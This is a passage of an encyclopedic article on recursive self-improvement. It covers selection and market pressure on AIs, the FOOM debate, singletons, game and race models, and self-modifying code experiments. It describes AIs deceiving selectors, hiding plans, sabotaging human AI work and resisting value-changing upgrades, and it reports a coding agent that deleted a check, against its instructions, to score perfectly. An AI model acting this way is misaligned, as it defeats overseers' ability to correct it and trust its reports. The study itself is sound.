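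The model is less informative about real AIs, which cannot work out the best plan in advance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it does not show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. The model's agent also cares only about the final state, so it cannot object to how it obtained something. The model includes other agents only as parts of a region whose reactions the agent can predict. The theorems therefore support Omohundro's claim about ideal agents with a fixed goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that developers should either avoid building agents that resemble these ideal ones or give them goals that properly cover the places where people live.

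### When cooperation pays

Mark Waser claimed in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Waser argued that cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, so intelligent systems must become ethical. Hall made a similar argument based on the gains from trade.

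In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would. Suppose trading with people would bring an AI 10 units of resources, while seizing their property would bring 30 but use up 25 in the fight. The AI trades, because seizure would leave it with only 5. If it later becomes strong enough to win using only 5, seizure would leave it with 25, and it would have no reason to trade.

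Waser's claim is thus most plausible when the parties have roughly equal power, and RSI could end that equality if one of them improved much faster than the rest. An AI that cooperates only because it is too weak to do otherwise also isn't friendly, since its goals do not include the good of the people it trades with.

### Variation, heredity and differential copying

The selection argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, their successors must tend to resemble them, and some variants must survive or spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three. Companies, armies and private users will adapt AIs to different purposes. Developers build new AIs by modifying old ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data. Some AIs will attract more users and imitators than others.

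If these conditions hold, even a small advantage can transform a population. Take a variant that makes up 1% of all AIs and grows by 12% each period, while the other 99% grow by 10%. The ratio of the variant to the rest after t periods is:

(1/99) × (1.12/1.10)^t

The variant makes up half of the population when the ratio reaches 1, at t = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10), or about 255 periods. After another 255 periods it makes up 99%. The rise from 1% to 99% therefore takes about five centuries if a period is a year, but less than a year and a half if it is a day. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters more than the time that passes, and AIs could go through very many generations in a human lifetime.

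The calculation does not depend on why the variant grows faster. It might be more accurate or cheaper to run. Hendrycks therefore needs further reasons to expect harmful traits to spread, and he gives several. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. People will switch off an AI they can easily do without sooner than one they depend on. An AI with more money, computing power and influence can also do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it. Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish" because they help an AI to spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

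Natural selection has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people from AIs. Animals often help others that can return the favour, and people would have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives, and a similar tendency in AIs could lead them to favour one another over people.

### When people decide which variants spread

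Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population. It separates the effect of selection from changes that occur during copying:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z measures the trait in each AI, w is the number of AIs it contributes to the next period (itself included), and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average difference in z between an AI and those it contributes. The first term is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when AIs with more of the trait spread faster. The second term is an average over the population and includes any change in the trait between AIs and their successors, including changes made by deliberate redesign.

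In the example, z is 1 for the fast-growing variant and 0 for the rest. Selection raises the variant's share from 1% to 1.018% in the first period. If people also find 5% of the AIs with the trait each period and retrain them to be like the others, retraining lowers the share by 0.051 percentage points. That is nearly three times what selection adds, so the variant declines instead of taking over.

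The variant cannot spread if people correct more than about 1.8% of it each period, because 1.12 × 0.982 is about 1.10. If they correct 1%, its share rises to 44% and stops there. The three conditions are therefore not enough to show that a trait will take over. That depends on how strong its advantage is compared with the rate of correction, which is zero for a trait that people cannot detect.

People can also act on the first term, by choosing which AIs to copy. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because both meet Lewontin's conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the distinction is essential for predicting which traits will evolve. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people control reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of offspring,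 so they meet Lewontin's conditions too. But because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, many breeds are meek and obedient, which is nearly the opposite of selfish.

Domestication does not guarantee safety. As Boudry and Friederich point out, people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. The comparison shows that what the selector wants matters, but not whether AI developers can get what they want. At the time of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, Boudry and Friederich could say that people fully controlled which systems were developed and released, since GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing with other models in the wild.

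Boudry and Friederich give other reasons to think AI development differs from evolution in nature. Developers copy ideas from one another, so a good design can spread between AIs that have no common ancestor. Developers can also replace a design completely, whereas animals mostly change by small steps. These differences make biological evolution a poor guide to how AIs will change, but they don't prevent a design that leads AIs to take resources from spreading if developers find it useful.

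An advanced AI might work out what its selectors want and pretend to have that trait, which a dog cannot do with its breeder. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is close to circular, because an AI that deceives its selectors in order to survive must already be selfish. They add that selection could explain the selfishness only if it had grown over many generations without the designers noticing and reacting. But they explicitly leave out the instrumental argument, which can explain why an AI would deceive its selectors even if no earlier AI was selfish. An AI that wants only to win at chess has a reason to hide its plans from anyone who might stop it. If some AIs hide their plans better than others, selection then favours those that hide them best.

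### Market pressure

Developers need customers and must keep up with rivals, which influences the AIs they select. Boudry and Friederich deny that such competition always makes a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that helped bankrupt the airline Pan Am. In these industries, customers, regulators and courts all penalised unsafe designs.

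The comparison with aviation is weaker where the buyer does not bear the harm. Airline passengers are both customers and potential victims, so they have a strong reason to choose safe airlines. A company that uses an AI to win contracts could profit from the AI's ruthlessness while competitors and the public suffer. Customer demand would then favour acquisitive AIs, and only regulation and liability would counter it.

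AI may also be harder to regulate than nuclear power, because a nuclear regulator can concentrate on known faults, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, and also that developers poorly understand how AI works internally. They answer that breeders improved plants and animals for centuries without understanding heredity. But one of their own examples is potatoes that became poisonous after breeding reactivated a dormant gene, which suggests that people can control selection and still get a dangerous trait they did not select for.

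Competition can weaken the checks on a bad trait and also increase the market's reward for it. Hendrycks expects companies to reduce their checks after months in which an AI has needed no correction, because checks take time and money. In the numerical example, if the variant grew by 14% instead of 12%, people would have to correct 3.5% of it each period to stop its spread, almost twice as much as before. Domestication is therefore a good description only while developers can detect a bad trait and reject it without losing to a rival.

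### Societies of AIs

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a possible outcome, a society of software agents intelligent enough to build more intelligent successors. Agents that aim to acquire computing resources get more of them than agents with other goals, so they spread while the others perish. More resources would not end the competition, because the agents would soon use them up. Evolutionary or economic forces would therefore "breed" agents that want as much computing power as they can get.

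Hutter expects the agents to avoid constant war by limiting their hostility when that serves their interests. He compares this to the way economic competition has largely replaced war between countries whose weapons would make war a loss for both. People outside the society would be less secure. If the agents kept turning more matter into computers, people would have to compete for it with more intelligent rivals, and Hutter thinks people's only option would probably be to flee. If the agents instead made a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, they would be much less of a threat.

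Hutter moves quickly from agents that acquire resources to agents whose ultimate goal is to acquire them. The instrumental argument makes this step doubtful, because an AI that wants to help people can also see that it needs resources first, and may pursue them as hard as its rivals do. Selection favours neither while they behave identically, but the helpful AI grows more slowly once it starts using resources to help people. If it could grow by 12% a period but uses enough on people to grow by only 10%, it is in the same position as the declining majority in the earlier example. It could postpone helping until the competition was over, but people would get nothing in the meantime, and the competition might never end.

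Boudry and Friederich ask why superintelligent AIs would submit to blind evolution when they could plan their own. This is a strong point about a single AI. But in a group of rivals, each AI can design its own successor and still cannot decide whose successors prevail. The outcome can then be evolutionary in Mahoney's sense even if every AI improves itself deliberately. Hutter mentions that a society might escape this selection pressure if it has a government powerful enough to remove violators quickly, or if it consists of a single individual from the start.

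### Selection inside a single AI

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even a single AI would be subject to selection if it could maintain itself indefinitely without people. Its hardware would wear out, so it would have to keep making new parts. The parts and the code they store would vary, and variants that helped the hardware last or multiply would become more common. On this view, a single AI is itself a population, and selection within it eventually overrides any goal its designers gave it.

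Landry and Ellen argue that no controller could prevent this, because each variant's effects depend on how it interacts with all the others and with a changing world. They also argue that the outcome would be fatal to people, because selection would favour whatever suits the machines. Machines can survive a wider range of temperatures than people can, and making them requires extreme conditions, such as the 1,400 °C needed to melt silicon ore. Landry and Ellen expect humanity to end within hundreds of years, at most, of such an AI appearing.

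Critics answer that a feedback loop between an AI and the world need not amount to evolution. The AI could update its beliefs and replace its parts while a fixed core kept the original goal. Keeping several copies of the core would protect it against accidental changes. With three copies, a majority vote would correct any bit that is wrong in only one of them. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a particular bit during some period, the chance that at least two are wrong and the vote fails is about three in a trillion.

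Landry and Ellen accept that such errors are easy to repair. They worry about code that the AI has to change in order to learn, since there is no original copy to compare it with. This is a real difficulty, similar to judging whether a successor is an improvement. But they also claim that anyone who denies that evolution would occur must assume that no variant ever has an advantage. The earlier calculation shows that a variant with an advantage can still fail to spread if correction removes it faster than selection adds to it.

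Landry and Ellen would have to show that correction cannot keep up in order to prove that every design must fail, and they have not published a calculation of the rates. Some critics think that selection inside a superintelligent AI might be too weak to have a measurable effect before the sun dies. The estimate of a few hundred years is based partly on a projection that the world's energy use, if it kept growing at its historical rate, would produce enough waste heat within 400 years to melt lead at the Earth's surface. That projection would apply to any technology whose energy use kept growing, and it does not measure how fast an AI's goals would change.

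## Models of rivalry between AIs and between their developers

If one AI improves so quickly that no other can catch up, competition and selection among AIs end, and what follows depends on the values the winner has by then. If many AIs improve at about the same pace, competition and selection continue. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which to expect in a series of blog posts in late 2008, a few months after Mahoney asked SL4 for a model. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

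### One winner or many

Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from near the end of the debate, lists his positions without defending them. Once an AI can improve itself strongly and keep doing so, he writes, its abilities will rise to near the limit of its hardware, a jump he calls "FOOM". He thinks the jump will probably seem fast to people if it happens at all. A processor that performs two billion operations a second performs about 10^15 in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he regards everything in between as a narrow range for the process to land in. He thinks his argument would still hold if the jump took two years instead of a week.

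Whether the AI keeps its values during the jump depends on how well its designers understand it. Yudkowsky expects that, by default, researchers with shallow insight will build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable overall, but some may also shift its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee the effects of its own changes, and from then on its values stay fixed, whatever they have become. In the outcome he wants, designers with deep insight build the AI from the start so that it never makes a change that might alter its values. Those values would have to survive a billion changes in a row. If the risks were independent, a 99% chance of surviving them all would require the risk from each change to be no more than about one in 100 billion, far lower than testing could establish.

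Both stages of the default case have some theoretical support. Moser and colleagues' example of drift shows how a series of accepted changes can damage something the test misses, and the theorem about realistic agents shows why an ideal reasoner would then keep the goal it had reached. Nobody knows whether an AI can get from the first stage to the second. It would need a way to deal with the Löbian obstacle, and without one its values might keep drifting.

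Hanson doubted that a small team could get so far ahead of everyone else. He imagined a company called UberTool that finds tools good at improving one another and keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse and an early hypertext system, and in 1968 showed them to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the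 tools.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains did take over the world, although Engelbart did not. He attributed the difference to how quickly each gain feeds into the next and how much early gains make later ones easier. Unlike Engelbart's team, an AI could rewrite the mind that does the work, but Hanson did not see why AIs should build up an advantage more easily than people with tools.

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted them all. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when past wins bring the resources for later ones. They shrink when rivals can see what the leader is doing, when shared standards make copying easier, and when competitors need one another's products, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture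 mostly on deep insight, so one project could have the crucial ideas to itself. If progress comes in thousands of small pieces, as Hanson believes, no project is likely to hold more than a fraction of them, and many systems will advance together by trading and sharing the rest.

Hanson also argued from history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the rise of farming and industry led to much less inequality between competitors. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily in the later cases, and he considered it a good sign for the future. These are very few cases from which to predict the effects of AI.

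### Secret and shared progress

Copying puts a ceiling on how large a lead can get. Suppose rivals can reproduce everything the leader has done after a delay D, and the leader's capability doubles every T. The leader can then be at most 2^(D/T) times as capable as its rivals. With a delay of six months, the ceiling is:

| Leader's capability doubles every | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times |
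| Month | 64 times |
| Week | About 67 million times |

Leaks that keep competitors roughly even when progress is at an ordinary pace could therefore fail to do so during an intelligence explosion. Hanson's outcome requires copying to speed up along with progress, while Yudkowsky's requires the leader to keep its methods secret for many doublings. The ceiling also assumes that rivals have the hardware to run what they copy. Yudkowsky pointed out that many competitors can use the same good design at once, but an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them.

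Projects can share progress by selling it as well as by letting it leak. An AI that designs better algorithms still needs chips, and the fastest way to get them may be to earn the money by working for other people. If the best algorithms are also for sale, any rival with enough money can assemble an AI as good as the leader's. A single winner is more likely if the most valuable improvements are those a project makes for itself and never sells.

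A slow FOOM would be hard to hide. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson said that if FOOM took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but has been done. Another commenter gave the example of hedge funds, which keep their source code secret. But someone else asked what a project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's programming.

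### When competition ends

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that this agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. The agency could be an AI that has been through an intelligence explosion, but LessWrong's *Singleton* also gives the example of a world government with surveillance and mind-control technologies. It would not have to manage everything itself, and could allow many ways of life within limits it enforced.

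The argument that selection favours acquisitive AIs does not apply to a singleton, because no rival can outgrow it. Bostrom argues that a good singleton would solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers. For example, AIs that spend resources on people would no longer lose ground to AIs that do not. A bad singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power, and nobody outside it could correct the mistake. The outcome depends on the singleton's goals when it takes power, so Yudkowsky wants designers to settle those goals before FOOM.

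Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition because he did not want programmers to give the AI their own moral or political views. The AI would work out what humanity's values would be after full reflection, and adopt those with the most coherent support. Hanson replied that this would still be its builders' preference, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who volunteers to cut a pie into equal shares, which is morally different from seizing all of it. This answers a complaint about motives, but it doesn't assure a rival government that the project will divide the pie as promised, so the rival might still try to stop the project or finish first.

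A singleton also has to prevent internal threats, which for a self-improving AI include its own successors. Two authors have argued that this danger would lead a rational AI to hold back from improving itself.

### An AI that avoids stronger assistants

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from a "jungle economy", in which the strong take whatever they like from the weak. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and holds f(s) units of resources. Taking from a weaker agent uses up no resources, and the weak cannot join forces. Gans adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is stronger than everyone else and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them.

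Power is not free, however. The AI begins with a strength of 0 and must spend c(y) units of resources to reach strength y. It chooses y to get as many resources as possible after this cost:

net resources = ∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI takes everything if each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up. Suppose people all hold the same amount, and their holdings add up to 1. If reaching strength y uses up y²/4, the AI goes to y = 1, takes everything, and has 0.75 left to make into paperclips. If reaching strength y uses up y², the AI stops at y = 1/2, because any further strength would use up more than it could take, and the stronger half of the population keeps its property.

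So far the AI can buy strength directly. Gans then makes two assumptions about self-improvement:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, because specialists learn better and faster.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Anyone who switches on such a specialist may lose control of it. According to Gans, a control problem exists when the new AI has different interests from its maker, becomes stronger than its maker, and wants more resources than its maker and all weaker agents hold. A paperclip AI would have this problem with a power specialist, which would spend every resource it could get, including the paperclip AI's own, on gaining more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

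The paperclip AI can still employ a research specialist that looks for better ways to make paperclips. The research specialist does not gain power, and it has the same reason as the paperclip AI not to switch on an AI that specializes in gaining power. The paperclip AI must therefore get its resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence leaves people no worse off.

Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI gave the power specialist the goal of handing over what it takes, the specialist would keep gaining power in case it needed more, because it could never be certain that its job was done. A more serious objection is that an AI might become more powerful without creating a separate agent. If it also kept its original goal, it would seek power as before. Gans says that his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. Safety researchers usually want an AI to preserve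 its goal, but here that would remove the AI's reason for restraint.

Gans's result also depends on nobody else switching on a power specialist. If a rival AI or an army is about to do so, the paperclip AI gains nothing by holding back, because it expects to lose everything either way.

### An AI that fears its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) without assuming that self-improvement requires specialists. He applies the standard reasons for people to fear advanced AI to an AI deciding whether to improve itself. These reasons are that an AI can combine any level of ability with almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to seek power and protect itself, and that nobody knows how to ensure that a powerful AI shares its maker's goals. When Salib writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he means that it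 would act as if it did.

An AI could end up competing with its successor even if it copied its own goal into it, an ability that might seem to give it an advantage over people. If the AI's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that it makes itself, the copy will try to maximise the number that the copy makes, and the two will compete for steel. The AI could avoid this by having both pursue the same objective, such as the one its designers trained it on.

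Salib argues that even this may fail, because an AI can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in a setting with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might find that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider the casting a waste of metal. The first AI could not easily copy its goal into the successor either, because that goal, unlike the readable code of the training objective, is spread across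 billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI that can improve itself before it sees the danger will do so until it sees it. One that can already align its successors has no reason to wait. Salib expects AIs to see the danger first and solve alignment last, because that is the order of increasing difficulty. Most people can understand the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

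So far, people have decided what AIs work on. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could. The AI trained a small one without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and tested many changes, apparently with some success. This shows that an AI may build and improve other AIs because someone asks, whether or not doing so serves any goal of its own. It does not refute Salib, because the new model was far weaker than the AI that made it and posed no threat to it.

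Salib accepts that an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself safely. He argues that AIs are likely to solve alignment before they can improve themselves only if alignment is the easier of the two problems, in which case people would probably solve it soon too. But alignment may be easier for an AI than for people, who have to align AI with human values that nobody can state precisely. An AI might have a much simpler goal to pass on. The pause in self-improvement would also be temporary. If people build superhuman AIs directly, Salib expects those AIs to solve alignment before people do and then build successors that serve the AIs' goals.

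Another reply is that an AI might count its successor as itself, much as people look forward to becoming wiser. Salib answers that identity does not matter, because an AI can build its successor or turn into it, and either way it must consider whether the result will pursue its current goals. This holds for the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues, which judges the future by its present goals. But their hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will have then, so it would have no reason to avoid the change. Salib's argument therefore assumes an agent that judges the future by its present goals, and nobody has shown that trained AIs will do so.

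Critics add that an AI could improve itself with little risk of changing its goals by using faster processors, a search engine, or temporary copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Several such steps might make it intelligent enough to check riskier ones. Salib grants that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but says it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, which people could stop. He is less confident that copies are safe, because a large group can behave in ways its members do not intend, as companies and governments do.

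Even if each AI preferred to stay as it was, rivalry could push them all to improve themselves. Salib thinks that AIs could avoid this more easily than people could. They could show one another their code, exact copies could predict one another's choices, and there would be few of them at first. They might also stop people from building stronger AIs by spoiling data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. This would delay an intelligence explosion by taking the decision away from people. The same AIs would have a reason to sabotage an upgrade meant to make them friendlier, since it would change their goals.

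### Whether to start

Developers also must decide whether to build something that may be dangerous to them, knowing that others may build it anyway. At an October 2026 event on the subject run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, some people described recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by choosing the harmful option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither chose it. Others at the event disagreed, so Vincent Conitzer, who attended, built a two-player game to test whether the description was right.

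Each player either starts RSI or does not. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and the other player's project brings no benefit. Each project also does expected damage r to both players. In the table, your payoff comes first:

| | Other player starts | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| You do not | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting changes your own payoff by 1 − r. You should therefore start if r is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1. If both players start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is worse than the 0 they would get if neither did whenever r is above 1/2. The game is thus a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer works through three values:

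| Damage r | Your gain from starting | Each player's payoff if both start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | Both start and both benefit |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | Both start and both lose (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | −2 | Neither starts |

Conitzer writes that most people at the event would put r much higher than 3/2. If they are right and the damage adds up in this way, a well-informed developer would hold back out of self-interest, even without an agreement.

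Two projects may not do more expected damage than one, though. Suppose that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger to the first, so if both players start, each gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. The other payoffs stay the same. With r = 3/2, a player who expects the other to hold back should also hold back, and get 0 instead of −1/2. But a player who expects the other to start should start too, because −1/2 is better than −3/2. This is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, but only if each can count on the other. The game is never a prisoner's dilemma under this assumption, because starting is better regardless of what the other player does only when r is below 1, and then both players benefit if both start.

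Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, the same arithmetic gives a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a stag hunt for r between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither player has any reason to start. An agreement needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. In a stag hunt, reliable information about the other side may be enough, because neither side gains by breaking an agreement it expects the other to keep.

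Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours who share a house and both like candles. A single candle may be enough to burn the house down. Neither would take the risk if they lived alone, but if one is going to light a candle anyway, the other may as well enjoy one too. He finds this situation strange, and his best explanation is that the neighbours got used to lighting tiny candles without harm and still expect each other to light candles now that the shops sell only large ones. Developers who have always pushed ahead with weaker AI may expect each other to push ahead with RSI for the same reason.

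The game also assumes that both players agree about r. At the event, the members of Conitzer's working group proposed very different conditions for starting RSI, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. He thinks they differed because they imagined different outcomes. The possibilities were a stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, an AI that runs factories and sends out space probes, and an AI whose reasoning people could not follow. When damage is not additive, a single optimist can set off a race. If one player puts r at 1/2 and the other puts it at 3/2, the optimist starts whatever the other does, and the pessimist, expecting this, starts as well.

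### How careful to be

Developers who do start must still decide how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

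A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e = 0, the team does not care who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when:

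s = μ/(e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
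| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. There are exceptions at other values of μ. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

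Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the model shows how competition could prevent a friendly AI even if every team knew how to build one. A team that could make its AI completely safe would choose not to, because the work would make it lose the race.

Conitzer's players can decide not to start, whereas in this race some team always builds the AI. Only the winner's precautions matter, so damage from several projects does not accumulate. The race also has only one winner, as Yudkowsky expects. If Hanson is right and several AIs keep pace with one another, a team loses less by finishing second, so it has less reason to neglect safety.

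Sharing methods could increase the danger if there is still only one winner. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. With e = 1, cutting the lead from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the safety level from 0.5 to 0.1. Teams that copy one another's methods would have smaller leads, so the winner would take fewer precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology, joint projects and mergers can build trust and so reduce enmity. With enough trust, the teams could also agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. Keeping capabilities secret makes the race safer in most of the cases they model, but they warn that it could make such an agreement harder to reach.

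## Experiments with programs that improve their own code

In the models of rivalry, an AI can improve itself or build a better one. Since 2023, researchers have built several programs that do this on a small scale. Nearly all of them rewrite a scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The model itself stays frozen, so its weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not change. To apply Mahoney's test to such a program, we need to know what proposes a change, what judges it, and whether the program chose that judge.

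Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. It used one program to generate others that solved given tasks, and updated the first program based on their scores. A language model proposed the changes, but people chose the tasks and the scoring, so the process was evolutionary in Mahoney's sense.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming tasks. They began with a single coding agent, a frozen model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and repeated these steps 80 times:

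1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

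One benchmark, SWE-bench, tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% in a run of about two weeks. The other benchmark, Polyglot, has tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. That gain is nearly a third smaller, as one would expect if the search had partly selected for luck or for quirks of those 50 tasks.

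Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, for example, and a later one learned to replace a single passage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
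| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the system could not get better at improving, but it still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Most of the progress therefore did not require recursion. The archive made a larger difference than recursion did. At two points in the SWE-bench run, an agent that scored worse than its parent had descendants that beat all of their predecessors. A search that kept only the best agent would have abandoned those lines.

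The improved scaffold also worked with some other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

In another experiment, researchers wanted to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a made-up command and its result as plain text, claiming for instance that tests had passed when it had not run any. They had the scaffold put special markers around real tool use, so that copied markers in the model's own text would reveal the fault. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that such cheating was more frequent when agents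 could see the scoring functions, but this agent cheated without seeing them.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs that people give it but does not change its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop modeled on natural selection. A language model "mutates" some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the population. The system also preserves variety, for example by keeping programs that differ in length or complexity.

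People do much of the work of deciding what counts as an improvement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and scientists who used AlphaEvolve. These experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. This effort is easy to overlook because the search looks automatic once the evaluator is finished.

AlphaEvolve can still contribute to recursive improvement indirectly. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication routines among AlphaEvolve's applications, and AI development depends on all three. The results also don't depend on one company's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system and reports results that match or beat AlphaEvolve's published ones on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

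### Improving the improver

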